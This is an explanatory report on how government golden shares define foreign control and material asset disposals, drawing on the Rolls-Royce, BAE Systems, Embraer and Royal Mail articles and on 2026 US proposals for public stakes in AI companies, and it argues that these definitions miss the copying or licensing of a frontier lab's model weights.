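# Defining change of control and asset transfer in a government special share over a frontier AI lab

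## What is a government special share, and what would it protect in an AI lab?

A government special share, often called a golden share, lets a state veto certain decisions of the company in which it holds the share. The share usually has a token face value, earns little or nothing, and gives the state no part in everyday management. Britain made golden shares familiar in the 1980s, when ministers sold state industries to private investors and kept a single one-pound share in many of them. The British government still holds special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, whose rules also limit foreign ownership. The U.S. government acquired a similar share in U.S. Steel in 2025.

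A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A government that wanted to keep such a lab's technology from passing to a rival state, or to an owner it distrusts, might find a special share attractive because it costs almost nothing and leaves the lab in private hands. However, the special shareholder (the minister, president or agency that holds the share) can block only the events that the company's own rules define, and drafters wrote the standard definitions for companies that made engines or ran telephone networks.

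### How the veto works

A company can issue several classes of share, and its articles (its constitution, which American companies split between a certificate of incorporation and bylaws) set out the rights of each class. Company law generally stops other shareholders from changing a class's rights without that class's consent. Britain has such a rule, and Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has a somewhat different version. A right protected in this way is called a class right.

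A special share gives the state a veto by using the rule that a company cannot vary the rights of a class of shares without that class's consent. The state holds the only share of its class, and the articles treat certain listed events as variations of that share's rights. If the list includes the sale of a particular division, the board cannot sell it without the minister's consent. The other shareholders cannot override the minister, even unanimously, and they cannot remove the clause themselves because amending it is normally a listed event too.

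If the company goes ahead anyway, the special shareholder can ask a court to stop it. The shareholder needs to act quickly, because a sale that has already closed may stand even though the company's articles did not allow the directors to make it. English law, for example, generally protects an outsider who deals with a company in good faith against limits in the articles.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a description of the company's governance, describes the powers of ordinary stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue directors. Those powers can affect everything the company does, but a stockholder with 5 percent of the votes can be outvoted every time. The special shareholder, by contrast, always prevails on the matters listed in its share but has no say on any others.

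Governments can also block deals by statute. In the United States, the president can prohibit a foreign takeover on national-security grounds after a review by an interagency committee, and British ministers have a comparable power under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Such a statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it, and comes with penalties. A special share binds only one company, but it can cover deals that the country's statute leaves out. For example, the American review covers only foreign buyers, so a special share could add sales to domestic ones. The British Act already applies to buyers of any nationality. With a special share, the state also does not have to prove a security threat unless the company's articles require it.

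A special share is also harder to update than a statutory regime when a new kind of deal appears. A legislature can amend the statute, and an agency can often extend its regulations. A special shareholder who finds a gap in the articles has to persuade the other shareholders to vote to close it, and they may prefer to leave it open.

### The two classic triggers

Most special shares deal mainly with two events, a change of control and a disposal of assets. A change of control occurs when a person or group gains the power to direct the company. The company's articles have to define that point, usually by counting shares or votes. A disposal is a sale or other transfer of assets that needs the state's consent. Disposal clauses generally have a materiality threshold, a minimum size or importance, so that the minister does not have to rule on minor transfers.

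For a maker of jet engines, these two triggers cover most of what a government would worry about. Anyone who wants the capacity to build the engines must buy the company or its plant, and the seller gives up whatever the buyer gains. An official who watched the share register and the list of major assets would see the sale coming. The protection is incomplete, since drawings can leak and engineers can resign, but a rival with a stolen drawing would still need years and a great deal of specialised machinery to build a working engine.

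The change of control and asset transfer triggers are both based on the assumption that what matters about a company is either in its shares or in things it can sell. That assumption was reasonable in 1987, but it fits a frontier lab badly.

### What a frontier lab's capability consists of

The most concentrated part of it is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, and the weights are the result. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's help, or train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards.

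A lab also holds the code and data that produced the weights. These include the software that spreads a training run across many thousands of chips, the filtered training text, and the practice problems and grading systems that labs use to teach models to reason and act. An outsider who had this material along with the weights could build the next model as well as run the current one.

A lab also needs access to huge numbers of specialised chips to train models and serve customers, and it often rents them from a cloud company. Because the lab does not own rented chips, a clause on disposing of its assets may not cover its access to them.

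The last component is the staff. Much of a lab's knowledge exists only in its researchers' heads, such as which methods failed, which settings matter at large scale, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. A company does not own that knowledge the way it owns a building, and the researchers can resign.

An outsider can gain a model's weights without the lab losing them, because weights are files that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. After the files are copied, the lab can go on selling access to the model, its shareholders stay the same, and its accounts may show no sale, but a second organisation can now run the model. This is a capability transfer, meaning that an outsider has gained the practical ability to run, modify or reproduce the lab's models, whether or not ownership has changed.

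A veto over disposals may not cover copying, because "disposal" in its everyday sense means parting with something, and a lab that hands over a copy still has the original. A copy is also very hard to take back. A court can order an investor to sell its shares and then check the register to confirm the sale. It can also order a recipient to delete a file, but it will have trouble establishing that no other copy exists.

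The value of a copied model depends on what the recipient already has, so not every copy amounts to losing the company. Running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and without the lab's code, data and people, the recipient's copy falls behind as the lab releases better models. A government should therefore probably worry most about large technology companies and other states, which have their own data centres and researchers.

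### The American proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, public ownership of AI companies became a subject of debate in Washington. Writers in this debate use the term "golden share" loosely. American Action Forum's *AI*, an essay from a free-market think tank, treats "golden shares" as another name for direct equity stakes, and R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) discusses a proposed 5 percent stake in OpenAI. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks the more useful question of which forms of ownership spread the money AI makes and which strengthen public oversight.

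The most far-reaching proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who introduced S. 4825, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on June 18. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would tax large AI companies in newly issued stock until the Treasury held half of every class of their shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI business, which includes data centres, chips and robotics as well as the development or sale of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares outstanding, which would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury. Later share issues would trigger further tax so that the public's stake could not fall below half.

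Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund is meant to provide both income and power over company decisions. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, estimates that a 5 percent yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and, in the office's words, "block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders.

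The bill does not list decisions that need the commission's consent, so the commission's stake would not be a special share. It would still work much like a veto on two matters, mergers and sales of substantially all of a company's assets. Under Delaware law, either one needs the votes of a majority of the outstanding shares, so if the commission held exactly half and voted against, the other holders could not reach a majority.

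The commission would have less certain control over most contracts, including most technology licences, because they never go to a shareholder vote and it would have to stop them through the board. In a Senate speech reproduced by GovInfo, the government's publishing service, Sanders promised "equal representation on each company's board", but the bill only directs the commission to seat as many directors as its shares entitle it to. An investor could also buy the privately held half of a lab from its existing holders without a shareholder vote, and the commission would have no right to refuse. A special share with an ownership cap, which limits what any one holder may own, would cover that purchase.

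One part of the bill goes beyond shares and votes. It would prohibit AI companies from entering joint ventures with companies outside the AI business, and prohibit any entity with another line of business from owning an AI company. No official could consent to an exception. The prohibitions would not apply to a joint venture between two AI companies.

The American Action Forum objects that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing firms. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The objection has some force against a stake that brings board seats across an industry, but less against a share that only lets the state refuse a few listed transactions.

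President Donald Trump's remarks suggested a stake meant to produce income. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on June 5 Trump told journalists about a "concept" in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on certain economic issues. By then, White House officials had been talking for more than a year with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a plan for OpenAI to donate equity to finance a fund through which Americans could share in AI profits. The article does not mention a right of consent.

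In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). Altman's idea was that other leading AI companies would do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5 percent stake would bring in money, but it would not let the government block company decisions unless the company attached special rights to it, and the reported plan includes none. The American Action Forum thinks even a stake without such rights would need legislation, because Congress would have to create the fund and choose an agency to hold the shares.

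PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said in July that the two sides had not discussed a stake, though the Sanders bill names Anthropic as a past advocate of a sovereign wealth fund for AI. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund for public purposes. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so the arrangement gives no government or other outsider a say over a sale or a licence.

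Anthropic's Class T shares are rather like a special share. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes them as carrying a very small financial claim and existing to give an independent trust the power to elect directors. However, the trust is private and has no list of transactions it can refuse. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which a class right would prevent.

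As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to hold a special share in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The US government does own equity in many companies; Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, puts the number at 40. The closest case to a special share in an AI lab is probably Chinese. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok and also trains large AI models, and one of the subsidiary's three board seats. People often call that a golden share too, but a board seat in a subsidiary is quite different from a British-style right to refuse a takeover of the whole company.

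## How do existing special shares define foreign control and cap shareholdings?

The special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems impede a foreign takeover. Each company's articles limit any one foreign person to about 15 percent of the votes, and amending that limit requires the minister's consent. Neither company's articles list a change of control among the events that need consent.

The limit does not apply to British buyers. A British company under British control could buy every ordinary share in BAE Systems, and the special shareholder would have no right under the articles to refuse, although ministers could still review the purchase under the National Security and Investment Act. A government that also worried about domestic buyers of a frontier lab would need a different clause.

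### The 15 percent limit

The limit is in Article 54 of Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) and Article 33 of BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025). Both articles begin by calling it "a cardinal principle" that the company should stay under United Kingdom control, but neither defines control of the company. They use the percentage instead, presumably because directors can apply a number more easily than they can judge who actually controls the company.

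At Rolls-Royce the limit applies once a foreign person reaches 15 percent, and at BAE only above 15 percent, a difference that matters mainly to an investor who wants exactly 15 percent. Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026) lists 8,443,808,552 ordinary shares at the end of 2025, each with one vote, so a foreign investor would reach the limit at about 1.27 billion shares.

The two companies also measure a stake differently, which could matter a good deal in a lab. BAE's test is whether a foreign person's shares carry more than 15 percent of the votes. The Rolls-Royce definition compares the *number of shares* a foreign person has with 15 percent of the *votes*, which works only because each ordinary share has one vote. Many technology companies give their founders shares with ten votes each. If a lab had 90 million one-vote shares and 10 million ten-vote shares, there would be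 190 million votes, and 15 percent of them would be 28.5 million. A foreign buyer of all the ten-vote shares would have 53 percent of the votes but only 10 million shares, and on a literal reading would be well under the limit. A court would probably read the clause more sensibly, but a drafter has no reason to rely on that.

Rolls-Royce's shareholders voted to adopt new articles on 23 May 2024 (Rolls-Royce, 2024). The company's later *Annual Report 2024* gives the same 15 percent limit but not the detailed definitions, so some of the 2022 wording may have changed. Its *Results of Annual General Meeting* (2025, 2026) include no resolution to amend the articles again. BAE's current wording includes amendments of 7 May 2025.

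Both companies' articles also let the board and the special shareholder modify these rules by regulation, without a shareholder vote. A regulation can raise the 15 percent limit for a foreign person but cannot lower it. It could apparently also widen a definition, such as who counts as foreign. If the board agreed, this would close a gap in the rules faster than a vote of all the shareholders.

### What counts as an interest in a share

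Both companies apply the limit to anyone with an "interest" in a share, because the registered holder is often a bank or nominee company holding it for someone else. They take the meaning of "interest" from DTR 5, the British disclosure rules that make investors in listed companies report large holdings. Under those rules, an investor has to count votes it can direct through a company it controls as well as the shares in its own name, so a foreign company that buys through a British subsidiary has an interest in the shares the subsidiary holds.

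BAE Systems extends the definition to any right, under a formal or informal agreement, to influence how somebody else uses a share, which matters mainly when investors work together. It also excludes several kinds of holder with no real stake of their own, including clearing houses, bare trustees (who simply hold shares for someone else) and, for three months, underwriters who have had to buy shares they had agreed to place with investors.

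The two companies treat doubt about ownership in nearly opposite ways. BAE's articles treat a person as having an interest in shares if the directors resolve that they have made reasonable enquiries and still cannot tell whether that person has one. Rolls-Royce's board may assume that a share is not foreign-held unless someone has identified it as foreign-held or a director has reason to believe it is. However, the board can require anyone who reports a holding of 3 percent or more to declare whether they are foreign, and it can overrule the answer at its absolute discretion.

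A privately held lab could not simply copy these definitions, because DTR 5 applies to companies whose shares trade on a public market and a private company receives no regular reports under it. The lab's articles would have to create a duty to report, and articles bind a company's shareholders more easily than they bind the people who own or control those shareholders.

### Who counts as foreign

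An individual counts as foreign unless they hold British citizenship or one of two residual kinds of British nationality. Residence and other citizenships don't matter, so a French citizen who has lived in London for thirty years is foreign, but someone with both British and Russian citizenship who lives in Moscow is not.

A company is foreign unless it is incorporated in the United Kingdom and has its principal place of business and central management there. For this purpose the United Kingdom includes the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, so an investment company incorporated and run in Jersey counts as British. Foreign governments and their agencies also count as foreign persons. The same limit applies to an American pension fund and a Chinese state company, because the articles do not distinguish between allies and rivals.

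These rules would be easy to avoid if a foreign buyer could simply set up a company in London. Both sets of articles therefore include a third category, the "Corporation under Foreign Control", for British companies with strong foreign ties. The definition has two conditions:

- At least one third of the directors are foreign, or are accustomed to following the suggestions, instructions or directions of foreigners.
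- Foreigners hold shares carrying more than 30 percent of the votes.

Rolls-Royce treats a shareholder as foreign only if it meets both conditions, while BAE Systems requires just one. For example, a British investment company might buy 20 percent of each manufacturer. Three unrelated foreign funds each hold 15 percent of the investment company's votes, and two of its nine directors are foreign. The other seven are British and take no instructions from abroad. At BAE, the investment company is a foreign person because foreigners hold 45 percent of its votes, so its stake exceeds the limit. At Rolls-Royce, it counts as British because it does not meet the condition about directors, so it could buy more shares. The rule on interests would not prevent this, because none of the three funds controls the investment company.

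The result changes with the make-up of the investment company's board and shareholders:

| Foreign directors, out of nine | Votes in foreign hands | Under the Rolls-Royce definition | Under the BAE Systems definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | British | British |
| 3 | 20% | British | Foreign |
| 2 | 45% | British | Foreign |
| 3 | 45% | Foreign | Foreign |

An investor can avoid the Rolls-Royce definition fairly easily by keeping foreigners to fewer than a third of the board seats. The board could still show that the British directors habitually follow foreign instructions, but it would need evidence of how they behave, and the investor would hold much of it.

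BAE's version has the opposite problem, since it covers many companies that few people would call foreign. Foreigners held 48.79 percent of BAE's own ordinary shares in March 2002, so BAE itself would probably count as a foreign person if it invested in a company with the same articles. This does little harm at BAE, where a company that counts as foreign can still hold 15 percent. It might do more harm in a frontier lab, because large listed technology companies, which tend to have shareholders all over the world, have been among the labs' main funders. Even so, "or" is probably the better starting point for a lab, since the special shareholder and the board can agree an exception for an investor they trust but are much less likely to notice an investor that the definition has missed.

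Both versions are also written for investors that are companies with directors and shareholder meetings. Much venture capital comes through limited partnerships, in which outside investors supply the money and a general partner makes the decisions. A fund with a British general partner and entirely foreign money might meet neither condition, because its outside investors have no board seats and no votes at a general meeting.

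### Shares that carry no vote

Article 33 of the BAE articles covers only shares that carry a vote, either ordinarily or in certain circumstances. Shares that carry a vote only in certain circumstances do not count toward the 15 percent limit until those circumstances arise, unless the directors resolve to count them. The directors can reverse that decision at any time.

The Rolls-Royce articles have a similar exception. The board does not have to act on foreign-held shares that currently carry no right to vote, though it may choose to. If a right to vote arises, the shares count automatically.

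At the end of 2025, Rolls-Royce had about 21.3 billion shares of this kind, called C Shares. It used to issue them in place of cash dividends, and they carry votes only on a proposal to wind up the company. There are two and a half times as many C Shares as ordinary shares, but their total face value is only about £21 million. Even at a winding-up meeting they would carry one vote for every 200 shares, or about 107 million votes against the ordinary shareholders' 8.4 billion. A foreign investor could own every C Share and gain almost no influence, so the exception saves the board from counting shares that have little bearing on control.

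Non-voting shares matter much more in AI labs. By early 2025, Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic through notes convertible into non-voting preferred stock, and Google's stake carried no votes either. Both investors are American, so a rule against foreign holders of an American lab would not have affected them, but a foreign government's investment fund could invest on similar terms.

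Suppose BAE's wording applied to a lab with 100 million voting shares, and such a fund bought 40 million preferred shares that have no vote until the fund converts them, one for one, into ordinary shares. The fund would own 29 percent of all the lab's shares but have no votes, so the limit would not apply. If it tried to convert everything at once, it would have 29 percent of the votes, and the directors would have to refuse to register the new shares. But it could convert 17.6 million, which would give it just under 15 percent of the votes, the most the articles allow a foreigner, and keep the other 22.4 million as preferred shares. It would still own 29 percent of the company.

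A convertible note is even less likely to count toward the limit, because it is debt. The disclosure rules count some rights to acquire existing shares, but they generally exclude rights to new shares that the company would issue on conversion. The noteholder would therefore probably have no "interest" in any share until the note converted.

A foreign investor without votes cannot outvote the other shareholders, but if it supplies a large part of a lab's money, it can ask for other things in return, such as information or access to models. A lab that needs more money next year has a reason to agree. The exception for non-voting shares therefore makes sense only if being outvoted is the sole danger. The articles also let the directors, who may have negotiated the investment themselves, decide whether to count non-voting shares. The special shareholder cannot make them count the shares.

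### The aggregate limit that BAE gave up

A limit on each foreign holder does not limit their combined holding. Four unrelated foreign investors could each hold 15 percent of BAE's votes, 60 percent in total, and all comply with Article 33.

Until 2002 BAE also capped total foreign holdings at 49.5 percent. BAE Systems (2002) announced on 26 March that the trade secretary, as special shareholder, had agreed to remove this cap. The change also needed shareholder approval, and the company's articles record an amendment on 3 May, the date of that year's annual meeting. The 15 percent limit on a single foreign holder, or a group acting in concert, remained.

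Foreign holdings stood at 48.79 percent the day before the announcement, less than one percentage point below the limit. If they had exceeded the limit before the meeting to abolish it, BAE would have had to send notices requiring some foreign investors to transfer shares, and no one could have voted those shares at the meeting. Under an aggregate limit, one foreign investor's modest purchase can put a listed company in breach because it is added to what all other foreign investors already own.

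Without the aggregate limit, the government no longer had a guarantee that British holders would have a majority of the votes. It also agreed to remove the provisions for a government-appointed director and to relax a rule that every executive director must be British. Under the new rule, a simple majority of the board, including the chief executive and any executive chairman, had to be British. Sir Richard Evans, BAE's chairman, welcomed the changes as reflecting "a more global business operating in a global market".

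This was probably a reasonable trade-off for BAE. Many foreign shareholders in large listed companies are pension funds and index funds, which rarely coordinate and have little interest in running a defence manufacturer. A lab funded by a few large investors would be in a different position, especially if several of them had ties to the same foreign government. Under an individual limit, the directors must show that those investors are cooperating before adding their stakes together, whereas an aggregate limit requires no such proof.

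### Embraer's limits on voting

The *By-Laws* of Embraer, a Brazilian aircraft manufacturer that the state privatised in the 1990s, limit foreign shareholders as a group by restricting the votes people may cast at a shareholders' meeting rather than the shares they may own, so no one has to sell. The Brazilian government's golden share lets it veto changes to these rules and, separately, the transfer of a controlling interest in the company.

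No shareholder or group of shareholders in Embraer, Brazilian or foreign, may cast votes equal to more than 5 percent of the company's shares. Embraer has about 740 million shares, so the limit is about 37 million votes.

The other rule limits foreign shareholders' combined votes to two thirds of the votes that the Brazilian shareholders present can cast, which keeps foreigners to 40 percent of the total. If they have more, the chairman of the meeting reduces each foreign shareholder's votes in the same proportion.

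Suppose that, after the chairman applies the 5 percent rule, Brazilian shareholders at a meeting have 180 million votes and foreign shareholders have 300 million. Foreign votes are limited to two thirds of the Brazilian total, or 120 million, so each foreign shareholder keeps 40 percent of their votes. A foreign investor with a tenth of the company owns 74 million shares. The 5 percent rule reduces their votes to 37 million, and the limit on foreigners reduces them again to 14.8 million. This is just under 5 percent of the 300 million votes counted at the meeting, of which 180 million are Brazilian and 120 million are foreign.

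The limit on foreign votes depends on how many Brazilian votes are present. If only 90 million were present, foreigners would be limited to 60 million between them, however many shares they owned. A Brazilian shareholder with the maximum 37 million votes would have almost a quarter of the total, compared with about an eighth at the better-attended meeting. The rule protects Brazilian control, but it can give a few Brazilian shareholders a lot of power when attendance is low.

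Embraer's bylaws also avoid some of the gaps in the British definitions. A shareholder who fails to prove that they are Brazilian counts as foreign, so the company does not have to find hidden foreign owners before the limit applies to them. A Brazilian company generally counts as a Brazilian shareholder only if Brazilian individuals control it, directly or indirectly, so any holding companies in between have to be checked too. The bylaws permit only common shares, so an investor cannot build a large stake in non-voting stock. Embraer can still issue convertible debt, but holders have to disclose rights to acquire shares at each 5 percent step.

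This method prevents anyone, including Brazilians, from controlling the company through their votes. That suits a manufacturer with widely spread shareholders, but many labs have a controlling owner. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind, and a 5 percent limit on votes in DeepMind would take control away from Alphabet without giving it to anyone else. If DeepMind's articles exempted Alphabet, the limit would restrict nobody, since anyone who wanted a stake in the lab would buy shares in Alphabet.

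## Which asset sales do existing special shares catch?

A buyer blocked by an ownership cap may offer to buy the company's assets instead. BAE Systems' special share carries no veto over asset sales, so the minister would have to use the National Security and Investment Act, which covers purchases of assets as well as shares, to block one. Rolls-Royce's special share carries a veto over disposals that reach 25 percent of the group, or 25 percent of its submarine-reactor business, on any of several financial measures. Those measures work badly for a company whose most valuable asset may not appear in its accounts.

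### Rolls-Royce's rule on disposals

Under Article 18(c) of the Rolls-Royce (2022) articles, the board may not dispose of the whole or a "material part" of the group's assets without the special shareholder's prior written consent. It may not bypass the special shareholder by asking the other shareholders to approve such a disposal, and it must use its powers over subsidiaries to stop them from making one. The company also needs consent to wind itself up voluntarily, which would otherwise be another way to break up the business.

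The board has to add together disposals made in the same transaction or in connected transactions. Otherwise it could sell a large division in five lots, each below the threshold. The articles do not define "connected". Five sales to one buyer under one agreement clearly qualify, but five sales to unrelated buyers over a year probably do not.

A part of the assets is material if it meets any of these tests:

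- Its net asset value (what the business owns minus what it owes) is at least 25 percent of the group's, according to the latest published audited accounts.
- The company will receive consideration for it worth at least 25 percent of the group's net asset value.
- Its average profit over the last three years, before tax and interest, is at least 25 percent of the group's.

The same tests apply separately to the nuclear business, which Article 18 defines as designing, making, selling and supporting reactors and reactor cores for submarines. This protects a small but sensitive part of a large company. If the group had net assets of £10 billion and the nuclear business had £400 million, a £100 million sale of nuclear assets would need consent even though it was only 1 percent of the group's net assets. A government could apply separate tests in the same way to an AI lab inside a large technology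 company.

If the special shareholder asks, the company's auditors settle the figures and may adjust them. But the minister has to know about a deal before asking, and Article 18 does not require the board to report a disposal that it considers too small. The articles of Royal Mail (2003), which the state then owned outright, addressed this by setting a lower threshold for disclosure than for consent. Most transactions needed consent at 25 percent, but the company had to announce them publicly from 10 percent and give the special shareholder the draft announcement at least 24 hours beforehand.

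### Share issues and transfers within the group

A company can lose control of a subsidiary without selling any shares in it. If the subsidiary issues enough new shares to an outsider, the parent's percentage falls and the outsider may gain control. Article 18(e) therefore treats a reduction in the group's percentage as a disposal, but the reduction cannot be material unless Rolls-Royce loses control of the subsidiary.

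Rolls-Royce SMR's *Shareholder Update* lists CEZ Group, BNF Resources and the Qatar Investment Authority as the three outside shareholders in the company, which is developing small civil reactors. If they bought newly issued shares, each purchase was a disposal under Article 18(e), but none needed consent as long as Rolls-Royce kept control. Civil reactors also appear to fall outside the definition of the nuclear business, which covers only submarine propulsion.

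When Rolls-Royce loses control of a subsidiary, the amount that counts depends on whether the subsidiary is in the nuclear business. Suppose a group with $60 billion of net assets wholly owns a subsidiary with $24 billion, and a share issue reduces its stake to 45 percent. If the subsidiary is in the nuclear business, the full $24 billion counts. Otherwise, only the 55 percent the group no longer holds counts. That is $13.2 billion, or 22 percent of the group's net assets, which is below the threshold. The board would still have to check the price and the profits.

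Transfers within the Rolls-Royce group are exempt, and the group includes every company that Rolls-Royce controls through ownership, even one in which outsiders hold 49 percent. With the same exemption, a lab could, without consent, send a copy of its model weights to a subsidiary nearly half owned by a foreign investor. Royal Mail's articles exempted only transactions with wholly owned subsidiaries, which is a safer rule for a lab.

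### A lab with $60 billion of net assets

Suppose an AI lab with $60 billion of net assets, mostly cash, chips and data centres, adopts the Rolls-Royce wording. Its accounts value its model weights at zero, and it has lost money every year. It wants to license the weights to another company, which would receive a copy. Assume that a licence counts as a disposal, which is far from certain.

The threshold is 25 percent of the lab's $60 billion in net assets, or $15 billion. Because the weights have no book value, they count as zero on the net-asset test, whatever they are really worth, so only the price can trigger the consent requirement. The lab could license the same files for $10 billion, which is 16.7 percent of net assets and would not need consent, or for $20 billion, which is 33.3 percent and would.

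The threshold also moves with the lab's finances:

| The lab's net assets | Threshold | $10 billion licence | $20 billion licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, after heavy losses | $7.5 billion | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| $60 billion | $15 billion | No consent needed | Needs consent |
| $85 billion, after new investment | $21.25 billion | No consent needed | No consent needed |

A lab that raised $25 billion from investors could therefore sign the $20 billion licence without consent once it had published its next audited accounts. Labs raise sums of this size. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If its net assets were about as large as its cash, a licence would have to bring in nearly $33 billion to reach the threshold.

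The lab could also sell several smaller licences. Two $10 billion licences to the same buyer would probably count together, but two to unrelated buyers would not. Royal Mail had to add up all its transactions over 12 months, connected or not, except those the special shareholder had already approved. If the lab's articles combined that rule with Rolls-Royce's price test, the second $10 billion licence in a year would need consent.

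Neither rule would catch a transfer for which the lab charged little or nothing. A lab that gave its weights to a partner, or published them for anyone to download, would receive no consideration and so fall far below the threshold.

### Payment in computing credits or instalments

A cloud company might pay for a licence in credits, which the lab would spend on renting chips. Article 18 counts the "value of the total consideration", which would include the credits. At list prices they might be worth $20 billion, which is over the $15 billion threshold. But if large customers normally pay 30 percent less, the credits are worth $14 billion and the licence does not need consent. They are worth even less if they expire or if the lab cannot resell them. The auditors' valuation would be final, but they could reasonably arrive at a figure on either side of the threshold.

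Instalments cause a similar problem. A buyer that pays $3.5 billion at the end of each year for five years pays $17.5 billion in total, but at a 10 percent discount rate the payments are worth only about $13.3 billion today. Article 18 does not specify which figure to use. Royal Mail's articles counted deferred payments at their maximum total, but this mattered only when Royal Mail was buying. When it sold an asset such as a building or a patent, the asset test used book value rather than the sale price. Model weights with a book value of zero would have counted as zero on that test even if they had sold for $50 billion, although separate tests of profit and turnover might have covered the sale.

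### Why the weights may have no book value

IAS 38 is the international accounting standard for assets without physical form, such as patents and software. According to IAS Plus' *IAS 38*, a company must treat its spending on such an item as an expense unless the item meets certain criteria, and anything the company develops itself must meet additional ones. Research spending never qualifies as an asset, but development spending can if the company shows, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and likely to bring in money. A lab might therefore be able to record part of the cost of a final training run as an asset. American accounting rules differ but also generally treat research and development as an expense.

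Even when a lab records a model as an asset, it bases the initial value on what the model cost. A model that cost $2 billion to train and was worth $100 billion to a buyer would enter the accounts at $2 billion at most, and that figure would fall as the lab wrote the cost off.

Models that a lab has bought are treated differently in its accounts. According to IAS Plus, an intangible asset bought separately or as part of a business automatically meets the requirement that future benefits be probable. If the lab with $60 billion of net assets had just bought a rival, it might record the rival's model on its books at $16 billion. Selling that model would need consent at any price, because its book value alone would be over the threshold. The lab could sell a model it had developed itself for $10 billion without consent, even if that model was better.

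### What the profits test does with losses

A part of the business is material under this test if its average profits are "not less than" a quarter of the group's. Suppose the lab lost $10 billion, $14 billion and $18 billion in the last three years, an average of $14 billion a year. A quarter of its average profits is therefore minus $3.5 billion. Read literally, the test would require the lab to get consent to sell a staff canteen that broke even, because zero is more than minus $3.5 billion, but not to sell a research division that lost $5 billion a year, because minus $5 billion is less.

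No court is likely to accept that result. The auditors may adjust the figures, but probably no adjustment would help, because a company without profits has nothing to take a quarter of. It would be sensible to ignore the profits test and rely on the other two. Under the Rolls-Royce articles, the board and the special shareholder could also replace the profits test by regulation.

The test would still produce odd results when the lab began to make money. If the lab lost $10 billion in one year, lost $4 billion in the next and earned $15.5 billion in the third, its average profit would be $500 million, and it would need consent to sell a minor product line that earned $125 million a year.

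Reported losses can also have little to do with how the business is doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion from the company's prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, the loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's stock rose, and the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Rolls-Royce's definition of profit excludes interest and extraordinary items, but it is unclear whether it would exclude a revaluation like this one.

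### Selling "substantially all" of a company

A drafter who doesn't want to rely on percentages might borrow a phrase from section 271 of Delaware's company statute, which requires a shareholder vote on a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Weinstein, Banks and Tannenbaum (2023) point out in *What Constitutes a Sale of “All or Substantially All”* that the same phrase appears in investors' veto rights and in loan agreements.

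Delaware's judges require a shareholder vote on very few asset sales. *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc* (Quillen, 1974) set out the usual test, under which shareholders must vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Signal, a conglomerate, was selling its original oil business for more than $480 million. The business made up 41 percent of Signal's net worth, 26 percent of its assets and about 15 percent of its revenue, and the judge ruled that no vote was necessary. Rolls-Royce's 25 percent test would have covered the sale.

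Strine (2004), in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.*, went further and read "substantially all" as "essentially everything". A newspaper company was selling Britain's *Telegraph*, which on one estimate made up 56 to 57 percent of its asset value. Strine held that the sale did not need a shareholder vote because the company would keep a profitable group of Chicago papers. The controlling shareholder argued that the *Telegraph* was more prestigious, but Strine considered prestige relevant only so far as it affected financial value.

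More recently, the cybersecurity company Mandiant sold a division that had brought in 57 percent of its revenue the year before. Weinstein and colleagues report that the court did not require a vote, partly because Mandiant was still a cybersecurity company afterwards. In an earlier case, a manufacturer did need a vote to sell a business with 51 percent of its assets, because it was giving up steel drums, its traditional product, for plastic ones. Weinstein and colleagues think a court could have decided either case the other way, so a minister could not rely on the phrase even for an ordinary sale.

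These decisions also depend on what the seller has left. A lab that licenses its weights keeps its own copy, so it could let another company run every model it has built without coming close to selling substantially all its assets.

A court might read the same words differently in a special share. Quillen noted that Delaware's supreme court, interpreting the phrase in a loan agreement, had looked at what the parties were "intending to guard against". Delaware's judges are also willing to look beyond book value, as Quillen did when he checked his conclusion against an expert's much higher valuation of the oil business. If Rolls-Royce's first test used actual value, a lab's weights would no longer be valued at zero.

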